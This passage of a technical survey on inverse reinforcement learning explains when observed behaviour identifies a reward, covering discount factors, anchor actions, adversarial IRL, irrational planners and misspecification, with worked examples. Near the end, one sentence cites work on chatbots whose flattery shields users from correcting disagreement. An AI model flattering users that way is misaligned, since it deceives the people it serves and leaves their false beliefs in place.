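With a discount factor of 0.5, a frequency of 62 per cent gives $b + 0.5D = 0.5$. The person who likes being in B has $D = 1$ and $b = 0$, the button-lover has $D = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, and the person who likes going to B but dislikes leaving it has $D = -1$ and $b = 1$. To choose among them, the observer needs a second equation, either from more evidence or from an assumption.

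### A second discount factor

Suppose the observer also watches someone with the same tastes but more patience, whose discount factor is 0.9, and this person presses "go to B" 71 per cent of the time. The two records give

$$b + 0.5D = 0.5, \qquad b + 0.9D = 0.9.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $0.4D = 0.4$, so $D = 1$ and $b = 0$. Only the constant remains unknown. The method works because patience changes the weight of later rewards but not of immediate ones, so two agents that valued only the button press itself would both have pressed "go to B" 62 per cent of the time.

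The two discount factors need to be far apart, because the observer divides by the difference between them. With a thousand presses from each person, the typical error in $D$ is about 0.24 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but about 9 for 0.5 and 0.51.

A bigger problem is that the two people may have different rewards. If the patient person likes being in B only half as much as the other does, they press "go to B" with log-odds of 0.45. The observer then gets $D = -0.125$ and $b = 0.56$, and wrongly concludes that both people mildly dislike B, when both like it. These values reproduce both records exactly, so the observer could not detect the error from the data. The method also requires knowing how patient each person is, although Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the reward and the discount factors.

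### A second environment

The second record can instead come from an environment with different dynamics, a different discount factor or both. Cao and colleagues prove that the behavior of two Boltzmann-rational agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their environments form a *value-distinguishing* pair. Any alternative reward that fits both records must be a shaped version of the true one in each environment, with a separate potential for each. The pair is value-distinguishing if this requires at least one of the potentials to be constant.

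Swapping the wires in room A alone is enough to distinguish the person who likes being in B, the person who likes going to B and the button-lover, because each then presses "go to B" in room A with a different frequency. This assumes that the person knows about the swap. Someone who likes B but hasn't noticed the new wiring keeps pressing "go to B" 62 per cent of the time, as a button-lover would.

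It is hard to check Cao and colleagues' condition directly in a large environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a test that a computer can run. With $n$ states and actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$, two records identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1,$$

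where $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ hold the transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. Each column stands for an unknown value of a state in one of the environments, and each row for an equation from one state and action. The rank counts the independent equations. It can't reach $2n$, because no behaviour reveals the constant.

For the original house with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the matrix is

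$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0.1 & 0\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.9 & 1\\ 1 & -0.5 & 1 & -0.9\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rank is 3, as required. If both people had a discount factor of 0.5, the rank would be 2, and $D$ would stay unknown.

In practice the observer has to estimate the dynamics, and small errors can make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which the matrix must pass by a margin that grows with the estimation error. Rawat and Rust, citing later work by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, add that passing a rank test does not guarantee successful transfer when data are limited. The error in the reward also depends on how different the environments' dynamics are.

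In simulations, the test was often easy to pass. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, changing the probability of a random move from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to pass.

Some rewards cannot be recovered however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the person also enjoys sunshine, and the weather changes regardless of what they do. A bonus for sunny days doesn't affect which button they press in any house or climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when the state includes such an *exogenous* variable, one whose next value depends only on its present value. This is a serious limitation because demand, weather and stock prices are often exogenous.

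### Predicting without identifying

An observer who can't identify the reward may still be able to predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with records of behaviour in two environments leads to the right policy in a third if and only if a record from the third would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. This condition can also be checked by comparing ranks.

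One experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The wind is exogenous, so the reward was never identifiable. But after four experts had acted under different wind patterns, a fifth added no information, and the inferred reward produced the correct policy under a new pattern.

A second experiment used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest as outside factors change its productivity. Two records, with the size of the fluctuations set to 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed for identification, but they were enough to predict the firm's behaviour with fluctuations of 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, existing capital and new investment), the two records identified it exactly, including the additive constant, because a constant reward is not a weighted sum of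 those features.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how quickly an experimenter can find the reward by designing the environments instead of taking them as given. The agent always acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state. An observer can't infer the reward's scale from optimal behavior, so Amin and Singh set the reward of the worst state to 0 and that of the best to 1.

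If the experimenter can rewire everything, the procedure has two stages:

1. Put the states in pairs, and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state of the pair. Its choice shows which one it prefers. A single experiment tests all the pairs and halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeat until one is left, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. Make the best and worst states permanent. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. If it takes the gamble, raise $\alpha$ for that state, and if it stays, lower it. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward, $1 - \alpha$.

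The number of experiments needed grows logarithmically with the number of states and the desired precision. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about twenty experiments are enough.

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that anyone could control an environment so completely. When an experimenter has only a limited set of environments to choose from, they propose picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of possible rewards, whatever the agent does. They tested this on 10 by 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none.

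With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward was above 5, even for the best of the many mazes and settings tested. After 25 mazes chosen by the paper's method, it was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random selection methods. The paper's method had reached 0.97 after 16 rounds. Most of the improvement came from using many mazes, however they were chosen, though the error with random selection seemed to stop falling after a while. In these runs the experimenter saw what the agent would do in every square of every maze, far more than a few recorded walks would show.

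### An action with a known reward

Often only one environment is available, so the second equation has to come from an assumption. Economists usually assume that every state has an *anchor action* whose reward they know. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of replacing a bus engine, where the known reward is the cost of a new engine.

Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this determines all the other rewards. Suppose the anchor action $a_s$ has a reward of zero. At temperature 1, the logarithm of its probability is $Q(s,a_s) - V(s)$, and $Q(s,a_s)$ consists only of the discounted value of the next state. Therefore

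$$V(s) = -\log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_s)\, V(s').$$

The observer knows everything in this equation except $V$. The equation has the same form as the one for the value of a fixed policy, with $-\log \pi(a_s \mid s)$ in place of the reward, so it has exactly one solution. The formula in Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 then gives the remaining rewards from $V$.

The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the anchor. The table lists different anchors, each applied to the same record from the house, with the resulting prediction of what the person will do in room A after an electrician swaps that room's wires.

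| Assumed reward | $D$ (being in B) | $b$ (pressing "go to B") | Predicted "go to B" in A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to A" earns 0 in A and 1 in B | 1 | 0 | 38% |
| "Go to A" earns 0 in both rooms | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Staying put earns 0 in both rooms | −1 | 1 | 84% |

All three assumptions fit the original behaviour perfectly. If the person likes being in B, only the first assumption's prediction is right, even though the other two assumptions sound at least as natural.

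The lecture note calls an anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it rules out no behaviour. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". These descriptions are compatible. Since an anchor is consistent with any behaviour, observing behaviour can't show that it is wrong, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the invoice for the engine.

Recent methods allow a wider choice of normalisations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers cases where, in each state, some known weighted combination of the rewards has a known value. The method estimates the policy with an ordinary classifier and the action values with regressions, and in experiments it recovered rewards better than an earlier method, DeepPQR. It makes the calculation easier, but it doesn't make the normalisation more likely to be true. In the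 house, assuming that the two buttons' rewards average zero in each room gives the button-lover's rewards again.

### A reward that stays the same until a known end

If the process ends at a known time, the last choices are especially informative because they affect little or nothing afterwards. Suppose the person in the house presses a button twice and then goes home, and doesn't care which room they leave from. On the last press only the bonus for the button matters, so the log-odds are $b$. On the press before, they are $b + 0.5D$. A person who likes being in B presses "go to B" 62 per cent of the time on the first press and 50 per cent on the second, while a person who likes the button itself presses it 62 per cent of the time on both. The last press gives the same kind of evidence as a choice made by a person with a discount factor of zero.

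In 2021, Kuno Kim and co-authors proved a general result of this kind for deterministic worlds. Cao and colleagues extended it to random outcomes and to any known reward at the end. In a deterministic world where the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ steps, a horizon of $d + 1$ steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. In the house, $d$ is 1, so two presses are enough. The observer needs many episodes because each one shows only one last press.

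The reward must stay the same over time, and the observer must make the right assumption about whether the final room matters. Suppose the person who likes B will sleep in whichever room they end up in, and sleeping in B is also worth 1 more to them. They now press "go to B" 62 per cent of the time on both presses. An observer who assumes that the final room doesn't matter will wrongly conclude that they like pressing the button.

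### A reward that depends only on the state

If the reward depends only on the state, there can be no bonus for the button, so $b = 0$. The first equation then becomes $0.5D = 0.5$, which gives $D = 1$. One record from one house is therefore enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

Observed behaviour can show this assumption to be false, which it can't do for an anchor. A state-only reward in the house implies the same frequency of "go to B" in both rooms, since the buttons lead to the same places from either. If the frequencies differ, no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues generalise this check to whether a system of linear equations has a solution. Behaviour can pass the check even when the reward isn't state-only, as the button-lover's does. The observer then predicts that the button-lover will press "go to B" in A 38 per cent of the time after the rewiring, but the actual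 figure is 62 per cent.

Even a correct state-only assumption doesn't always determine the reward. Imagine a larger house with two rooms upstairs and two downstairs, in which every button leads to a room on the other floor. Choose any number $c$, add $c$ to the reward upstairs and subtract $c/\gamma$ from the reward downstairs. For someone who starts upstairs, the changes add up to

$$c - \gamma \cdot \frac{c}{\gamma} + \gamma^2 c - \gamma^3 \cdot \frac{c}{\gamma} + \cdots = 0.$$

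For someone who starts downstairs they add up to $-c/\gamma$. Neither total depends on which buttons the person presses, so the behaviour stays the same. With $c = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.5, a person who was indifferent between the floors now gains 1 upstairs and loses 2 downstairs. No record from this house could show this change, because the person chooses a room but never a floor.

Observing a more patient person wouldn't help here, because that person can't choose a floor either. Rolland and colleagues prove that records of behavior under two different discount factors identify an unrestricted reward in exactly those environments where a single record identifies a reward that depends only on the state.

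The same obstacle can arise when the process has a fixed end. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, give a test for finite horizons that runs in polynomial time, whereas the time needed to check Cao and colleagues' condition grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They applied the test to a 5 by 5 grid in which a move succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise sends the agent to a random neighbouring square or leaves it in place. With a horizon of 15 steps, the reward was identifiable from any starting square. It was no longer identifiable when they removed the possibility of staying in place. This is because, if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move then changes the colour of the agent's square, whichever action it chooses.

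### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

*Adversarial IRL*, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, builds the state-only assumption into a method for large problems. Like GAIL, it trains a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, but it gives the discriminator a particular structure:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

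Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a move came from the demonstrator, and $\pi$ is the learner's policy. Neural networks represent $g$ and $h$. The part with $h$ has the form of potential shaping and is meant to account for the future reward the demonstrator expects, so that $g$ represents only the reward itself.

Once the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every move. This requires $e^f = \pi(a \mid s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at temperature 1 in a deterministic environment, that logarithm is $R(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. In the house, $f$ is −0.97 for a move to A and −0.47 for a move to B, from either room. The values of $f$ for the two moves out of the same room differ by $0.5\,[h(B) - h(A)] = 0.5$, so $h(B) - h(A) = 1$. Moves to the same room have the same $f$,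 so $g(B) - g(A) = h(B) - h(A) = 1$. Thus $g$ recovers the reward up to a constant.

Fu and co-authors prove that this works in general if the dynamics are deterministic and both the true reward and $g$ depend only on the state. They also need a condition to exclude worlds like the house with two floors. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state, and these links must connect all the states. Cao and colleagues object that the original statement leaves the role of the actions unclear. In a world with only one action, random transitions could link all the states, but watching an agent that has no choices reveals nothing about its reward. Cao and colleagues show that the condition is exactly right for deterministic worlds, and for random ones with enough different actions.

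If $g$ may also depend on the action, the decomposition fails, because setting $g$ to the logarithm of the policy and $h$ to zero fits the discriminator equally well. This choice gives the trivial estimator again. According to Rawat and Rust, the decomposition is only approximate when the dynamics are random.

In Fu and co-authors' experiment, a disabled ant trained with the reward from adversarial IRL learned a new, crawling gait. The learned reward was therefore still useful after one large change to the ant's body, but it may not be the true one, since several different rewards could favour crawling in the same direction.

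### Leaving as the known action

State-only rewards suit a model of an ant better than a model of a customer, because a customer has to pay for some actions and not for others. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. The study keeps the structure of adversarial IRL but lets the reward depend on the action. It anchors the rewards by setting a reader's reward to zero from the moment they quit.

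The action value of quitting is zero, so at temperature 1 the value of a given point in the story is $V(s) = -\log \pi(\text{quit} \mid s)$. If 5 per cent of readers quit at one chapter and 20 per cent at another, the values are 3.0 and 1.6. Comparing a chapter's value with the next chapter's gives the immediate reward for reading on. The state includes the text of the chapters, which a neural network processes, so the reward can depend on what happens in the story.

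Lee and co-authors used the estimated rewards to compare pricing policies. They found that a publisher earns more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free, because readers then keep reading through the weaker episodes and reach the ones they will pay for.

It is more believable that quitting for good is worth zero than that either button in the house is, but this assumption can still be wrong. If many readers reach a certain chapter around midnight, quitting there also lets them go to sleep, so it is worth more than zero. The model's estimated reward for the chapter would then be too low, as if readers had left because it was dull.

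Rawat and Rust report that the model, fitted to the control group in a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. How far this supports the anchor depends on what the experiment changed. If it only added a known amount to the reward for reading, every equivalent reward would have given the same prediction, including those with the wrong value for quitting.

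## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every method so far assumes a rule for how the person turns rewards into actions, such as perfect optimisation or a tendency to pick the better action. If the rule is wrong, more data can make the observer more certain of the wrong reward.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a woman called Beth who takes a longer route to a vegetarian café because the short route passes a donut shop. Suppose the donut shop is three steps from her starting point, and the café is five steps away by the short route and seven by the long one. The café is worth 24 to her on arrival, and the donuts 10. Beth discounts *hyperbolically*, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its full value.

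| Where Beth is | Donuts | Café by the short route | Café by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 24/6 = 4 | 24/8 = 3 |
| At the donut shop's door | 10 | 24/3 = 8 | – |

At the start, Beth would most like to take the short route to the café. But at the door of the donut shop she would rather have donuts, because she can get them immediately and the café is still two steps away. She knows that she would give in, so her real choice at the start is between donuts, valued at 2.5, and the long route, valued at 3.

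The models in the earlier sections discount every step by the same factor, and whatever that factor is, the long route is just a slower way to the same meal. With a factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between the two routes would take the long one about 6 per cent of the time. If Beth takes it every day, the observer has to conclude that she enjoys the long street or dislikes the short one. A helper who believed this might not offer her a lift to the café, and would expect her to keep taking the long route after the donut shop had closed.

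### Planners and rewards

An observer might try to avoid such mistakes by learning the rule and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work without further assumptions. Their argument has five steps:

1. Behaviour comes from a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$ together. A planner is any function that turns rewards into policies, so it includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and blunders. A pair $(p, R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.
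2. At best, watching someone reveals $\pi$, which is what they would do in every situation.
3. Every reward function fits $\pi$ with a suitable planner, for example one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.
4. The usual way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer simple ones, but some of the simplest pairs are absurd.
5. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

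A preference for simplicity therefore makes the observer favor other pairs over the reasonable one. The table shows some of the pairs that fit everything Beth does.

| What Beth wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| The café, and donuts when they are close | She foresees temptation and avoids it |
| Nothing | She acts as she does whatever the rewards are |
| To take exactly the step she takes at every corner | She always takes the most rewarding next step |
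| Not to take any of the steps she takes | She always takes the least rewarding next step |
| To avoid donuts and, even more, the café | She does the opposite of what her planner in the first row would do for these wishes |

In the third row Beth is fully rational, since her behaviour maximises the reward assigned to her. The last row reverses both the planner and the reward of the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, and the double reversal does not change what Beth does in any situation.

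Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits produces $\pi$, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. The pairs in the middle three rows of the table need little more than $\pi$ and a line or two of code, so they are close to this minimum. Reversing the reasonable pair takes only two minus signs. They also show that the problem remains if the measure counts running time as well as length.

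The claim that the reasonable pair is more complex is a conjecture. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A description of a reasonable planner has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may judge differently on different days. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour. They also have to assume a sensible programming language, because someone could design one in which the reasonable pair is a single character. There is no agreed definition of "sensible".

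Even if the conjecture were false and the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its exact opposite would be almost as simple. Watching Beth in more environments doesn't help either, because $\pi$ already includes what she would do in all of them. More environments did help an observer who knew how the person plans.

### What it takes to rule out the absurd pairs

People often agree in their everyday judgements of each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions which they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is that people don't systematically do the opposite of what is good for them, which excludes the last row of the table. On this view, preferences can't be learned from behaviour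 alone, and two observers with different normative assumptions could keep disagreeing about Beth however long they watched her.

Another reply is that a bias will show up across many tasks. Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he holds the tens. Both explanations fit her call, though they give her opposite wishes and opposite beliefs about who will win. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards could settle the matter only if the observer assumes that she then acts sensibly on her wishes.

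The same is true of methods that learn the planner from data. They need some tasks where the observer already knows the reward, or an assumption that the planner is close to noisily rational. They also need the person to plan similarly across tasks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and co-authors had significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019.

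Asking Beth why she took the long route doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and a perverse planner with the opposite wishes would give the same answer. Taking her answer at face value assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That is often a good assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence against relying on it completely. They describe studies in which the order of the questions changed people's reports of their own values, and in which some people changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

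### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues explicitly model particular ways in which people depart from optimal behaviour, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A *Sophisticated* hyperbolic discounter, like Beth, correctly predicts what she will want later, while a *Naive* one expects to keep ranking the options as she does now. A Naive person with Beth's tastes sets off for the café by the short route but ends up eating donuts.

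The model assigns a prior probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs, type, strength of discounting and amount of random error. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each combination after a recorded walk. Temptation explains Beth's walk only for some combinations of tastes and discounting. In the numerical example, where donuts are worth 10, the café has to be worth between 20 and 30. Below 20 she would settle for donuts, and above 30 she could trust herself to walk past them.

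Now suppose a noodle shop on the long route is closed. Beth may have wanted noodles, believed that the shop was open, found it shut and gone on to the café. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed will miss this possibility. If the observer allows for a false belief, what they can infer about her tastes depends on what she believed. She probably likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but her walk is no evidence either way if she thought it was closed. The explanations also call for different kinds of help, since someone with a false belief needs to know the opening hours and someone avoiding temptation needs a route without donuts.

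Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw walks that suggested a preference for the café, followed by a walk like Beth's or a Naive person's. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation in both cases. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier walks or knowing whether the walker was well informed. False beliefs and simple preferences now ranked above temptation for both the people and the model, because temptation explains the walks only if the walker's tastes fall within a narrow range.

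The third experiment showed 50 people three walks by one person, who ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. A model that included temptation gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the judges thought so too. The match between the two figures is weak evidence, because the human figure had a margin of error of 7 percentage points and a share of judges isn't a probability. Still, around half of the judges did not simply count choices. The comparison also measures agreement with human opinion, which may be wrong about the walker. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

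### Which errors are harmless

If every model of people is somewhat wrong, we need to know how wrong a model can be and still recover the right reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) makes this question precise. Let $f$ be the observer's model of how rewards lead to policies and $g$ the true one. A person with reward $R^*$ follows the policy $g(R^*)$, and the observer finds a reward $R_h$ that explains it, so that $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is *robust* to misspecification with $g$ if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ gives equivalent rewards when it is correct, that it can explain every policy $g$ can produce, and that the two models differ.

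Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a strong sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The results for the three standard models follow.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong temperature | Any agent who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
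| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy | A wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description |

A wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of plans stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about experts whose level of randomness differs from the assumed one. The error matters, however, if a helper has to weigh the inferred reward against a known cost. The theorem also assumes a single temperature for all of the person's choices. If the person is careful in A and careless in B, the observer would still infer the right optimal policies but might rank the others wrongly.

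Tolerance for agents that differ from the assumed model also has limits. A maximum causal entropy agent may prefer a slightly worse door because more routes lie behind it. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann formula with ordinary action values will then conclude the worse door is better.

A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics is much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that almost any natural model fails to be robust to either error, even by the weak standard of preserving the optimal policies. The only exception for the discount factor is a world in which actions don't affect what happens next. The discount factor matters because potential shaping cancels exactly only if the observer uses the right one. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or stop on the way, and shaping adds 90 to the reward for going to the stop and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. With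 a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a factor of 0.89, stopping becomes more attractive by 1. If the changes were a hundred times as large, stopping would become more attractive by 100.

Assuming the wrong dynamics can cause similar errors because, as with the red and green rooms, rewards that have the same average under one set of probabilities can have different averages under another. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour on a slippery grid, where a move may go straight or diagonally. On a dry grid, where moves always go straight, one favours going right and the other favours going left.

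An observer can have the wrong dynamics because the demonstrator has false beliefs. Beth plans using what she believes about the world. If she walks to a closed shop because she thinks it will serve her noodles, an observer who uses the real opening hours has the wrong dynamics for explaining her walk. Confusing beliefs with preferences can therefore lead to the same unlimited errors.

### How large the errors can be

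Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor or model of the dynamics doesn't guarantee a reward whose optimal policies are nearly right, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. Their 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards in three steps. It first replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by moving reward between chance outcomes, which removes the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies. It then divides each result by its length, so that scale doesn't count, and takes half the ordinary distance between the two. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward at that distance from the true one is about as good as one picked at random. The measure also gives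 upper and lower bounds on how much someone could lose by optimising the wrong reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics differ at all from the true ones, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. For small errors in the policy itself, no guarantee below 1 is possible for any model in which a small change in the reward makes only a small change in behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. In the two-room house, a person who likes B by 0.01 presses "go to B" 50.1 per cent of the time, and a person who dislikes it by 0.01 does so 49.9 per cent of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequency can therefore make one person look like the other, even though their preferences are opposite. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of parts that don't affect behaviour.

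These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad pairs. If the observer of the two-room house knows that the reward depends only on the room, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5 reduces the inferred advantage of B from 1 to 0.56. The observer still correctly infers that B has the higher reward, but gets the size of the advantage wrong. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may help, but the observer has to be sure that the true reward satisfies them.

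Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but they also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so that better models of people lead to better rewards. Their experiments on simulated and human data support this. In their 2024 synthesis, Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that many of its results depend on a technical condition that nobody has shown to be typical. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between rewards, since two rewards can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite ways. The proportional bound is therefore most relevant when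 other assumptions have already narrowed the reward to one candidate, as in the example of the two rooms.

### Discounting that changes its mind

Hyperbolic discounting causes problems even for an observer who knows about it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a gym example. Buying a membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits are successive steps with rewards of −1, −16 and 30, while going home has a reward of 0. With discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. After the agent buys the membership, the weights start again at 1, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and going home is better. Only exponential discounting, which multiplies by the same factor at every step, rules out such reversals.

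The example also shows that hyperbolic discounters can behave differently. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership but goes home, and a sophisticated one never buys it. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type. For the naive and sophisticated versions, they prove that unlimited data determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. For all three, the remaining ambiguity is generally too great to predict what the person would do with a different kind of discounting.

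The gym example shows why. We can change the reward for buying the membership from −1 to 14, for exercising from −16 to −46, and for going home after buying from 0 to −30 without changing how any of the three types behaves. At the start, joining and exercising is still worth 1, and joining and going home is still worth −1. At the gym, going home is still better than exercising by 1. But a helper might want to know what would be best for the person under steady discounting with a factor of 0.9. Joining and exercising is then worth 8.9 under the original rewards, so the person should join, but −3.1 under the altered ones, so the person should stay at home.

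Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment that must end within a fixed number of steps, unless the steady factor equals the weight the person puts on the next step relative to the present one. They call the exponential policy correct, which is a normative assumption. A helper who instead adopted the person's own discounting at the start would value joining and exercising at 1 under either set of rewards.

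### Errors in experiments and newer models

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used randomly generated problems and a simulated driving task to measure how much a wrong model of the demonstrator harms reward inference. They simulated demonstrators with various known biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The harm from the wrong assumption was far greater than the differences between biases. In one grid, a demonstrator who looked at most four steps ahead went to the nearby reward because the other was beyond that range. The Boltzmann observer concluded that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

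Biases that the observer knew about sometimes made inference easier, and Beth's case suggests how. Her detour limits the value of the café to between 20 and 30. A steady discounter with a factor of 0.9 would take the short route to the café whenever it was worth more than about 12, so that choice would set no upper limit on its value.

Recent work lets the demonstrator differ from the standard models in more ways. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) is about biases that come from limited attention, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets how far ahead people look vary with their situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, common in earlier work on biased demonstrators, that the person's policy stays the same while the observer watches. For example,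 someone new to town may pass the donut shop for a week before discovering the quieter street, so their early walks reflect ignorance of the streets as well as their preferences.

Other researchers ask what behaviour can reveal about the planner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour determines an agent's internal model of the world, and what range of actions the agent might take given what remains unknown. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) asks whether an observer can identify a user's bias from behaviour. It considers people with confirmation bias, who learn more from feedback that agrees with them, and chatbots whose flattery shields these people from disagreement that might correct their beliefs.

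*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a positive result for small mistakes. If the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment fits a single reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers to new environments as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does, apart from the usual sampling error. Beth doesn't meet this condition if the reward can depend only on streets and meals, because explaining her walks would require a penalty on the short street while the donut shop is open and no penalty after it closes.

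## Learning from state sequences without actions

Suppose the observer again has the right model of how the person chooses, but now has only a state sequence from a ceiling camera, with no record of which buttons the person pressed.

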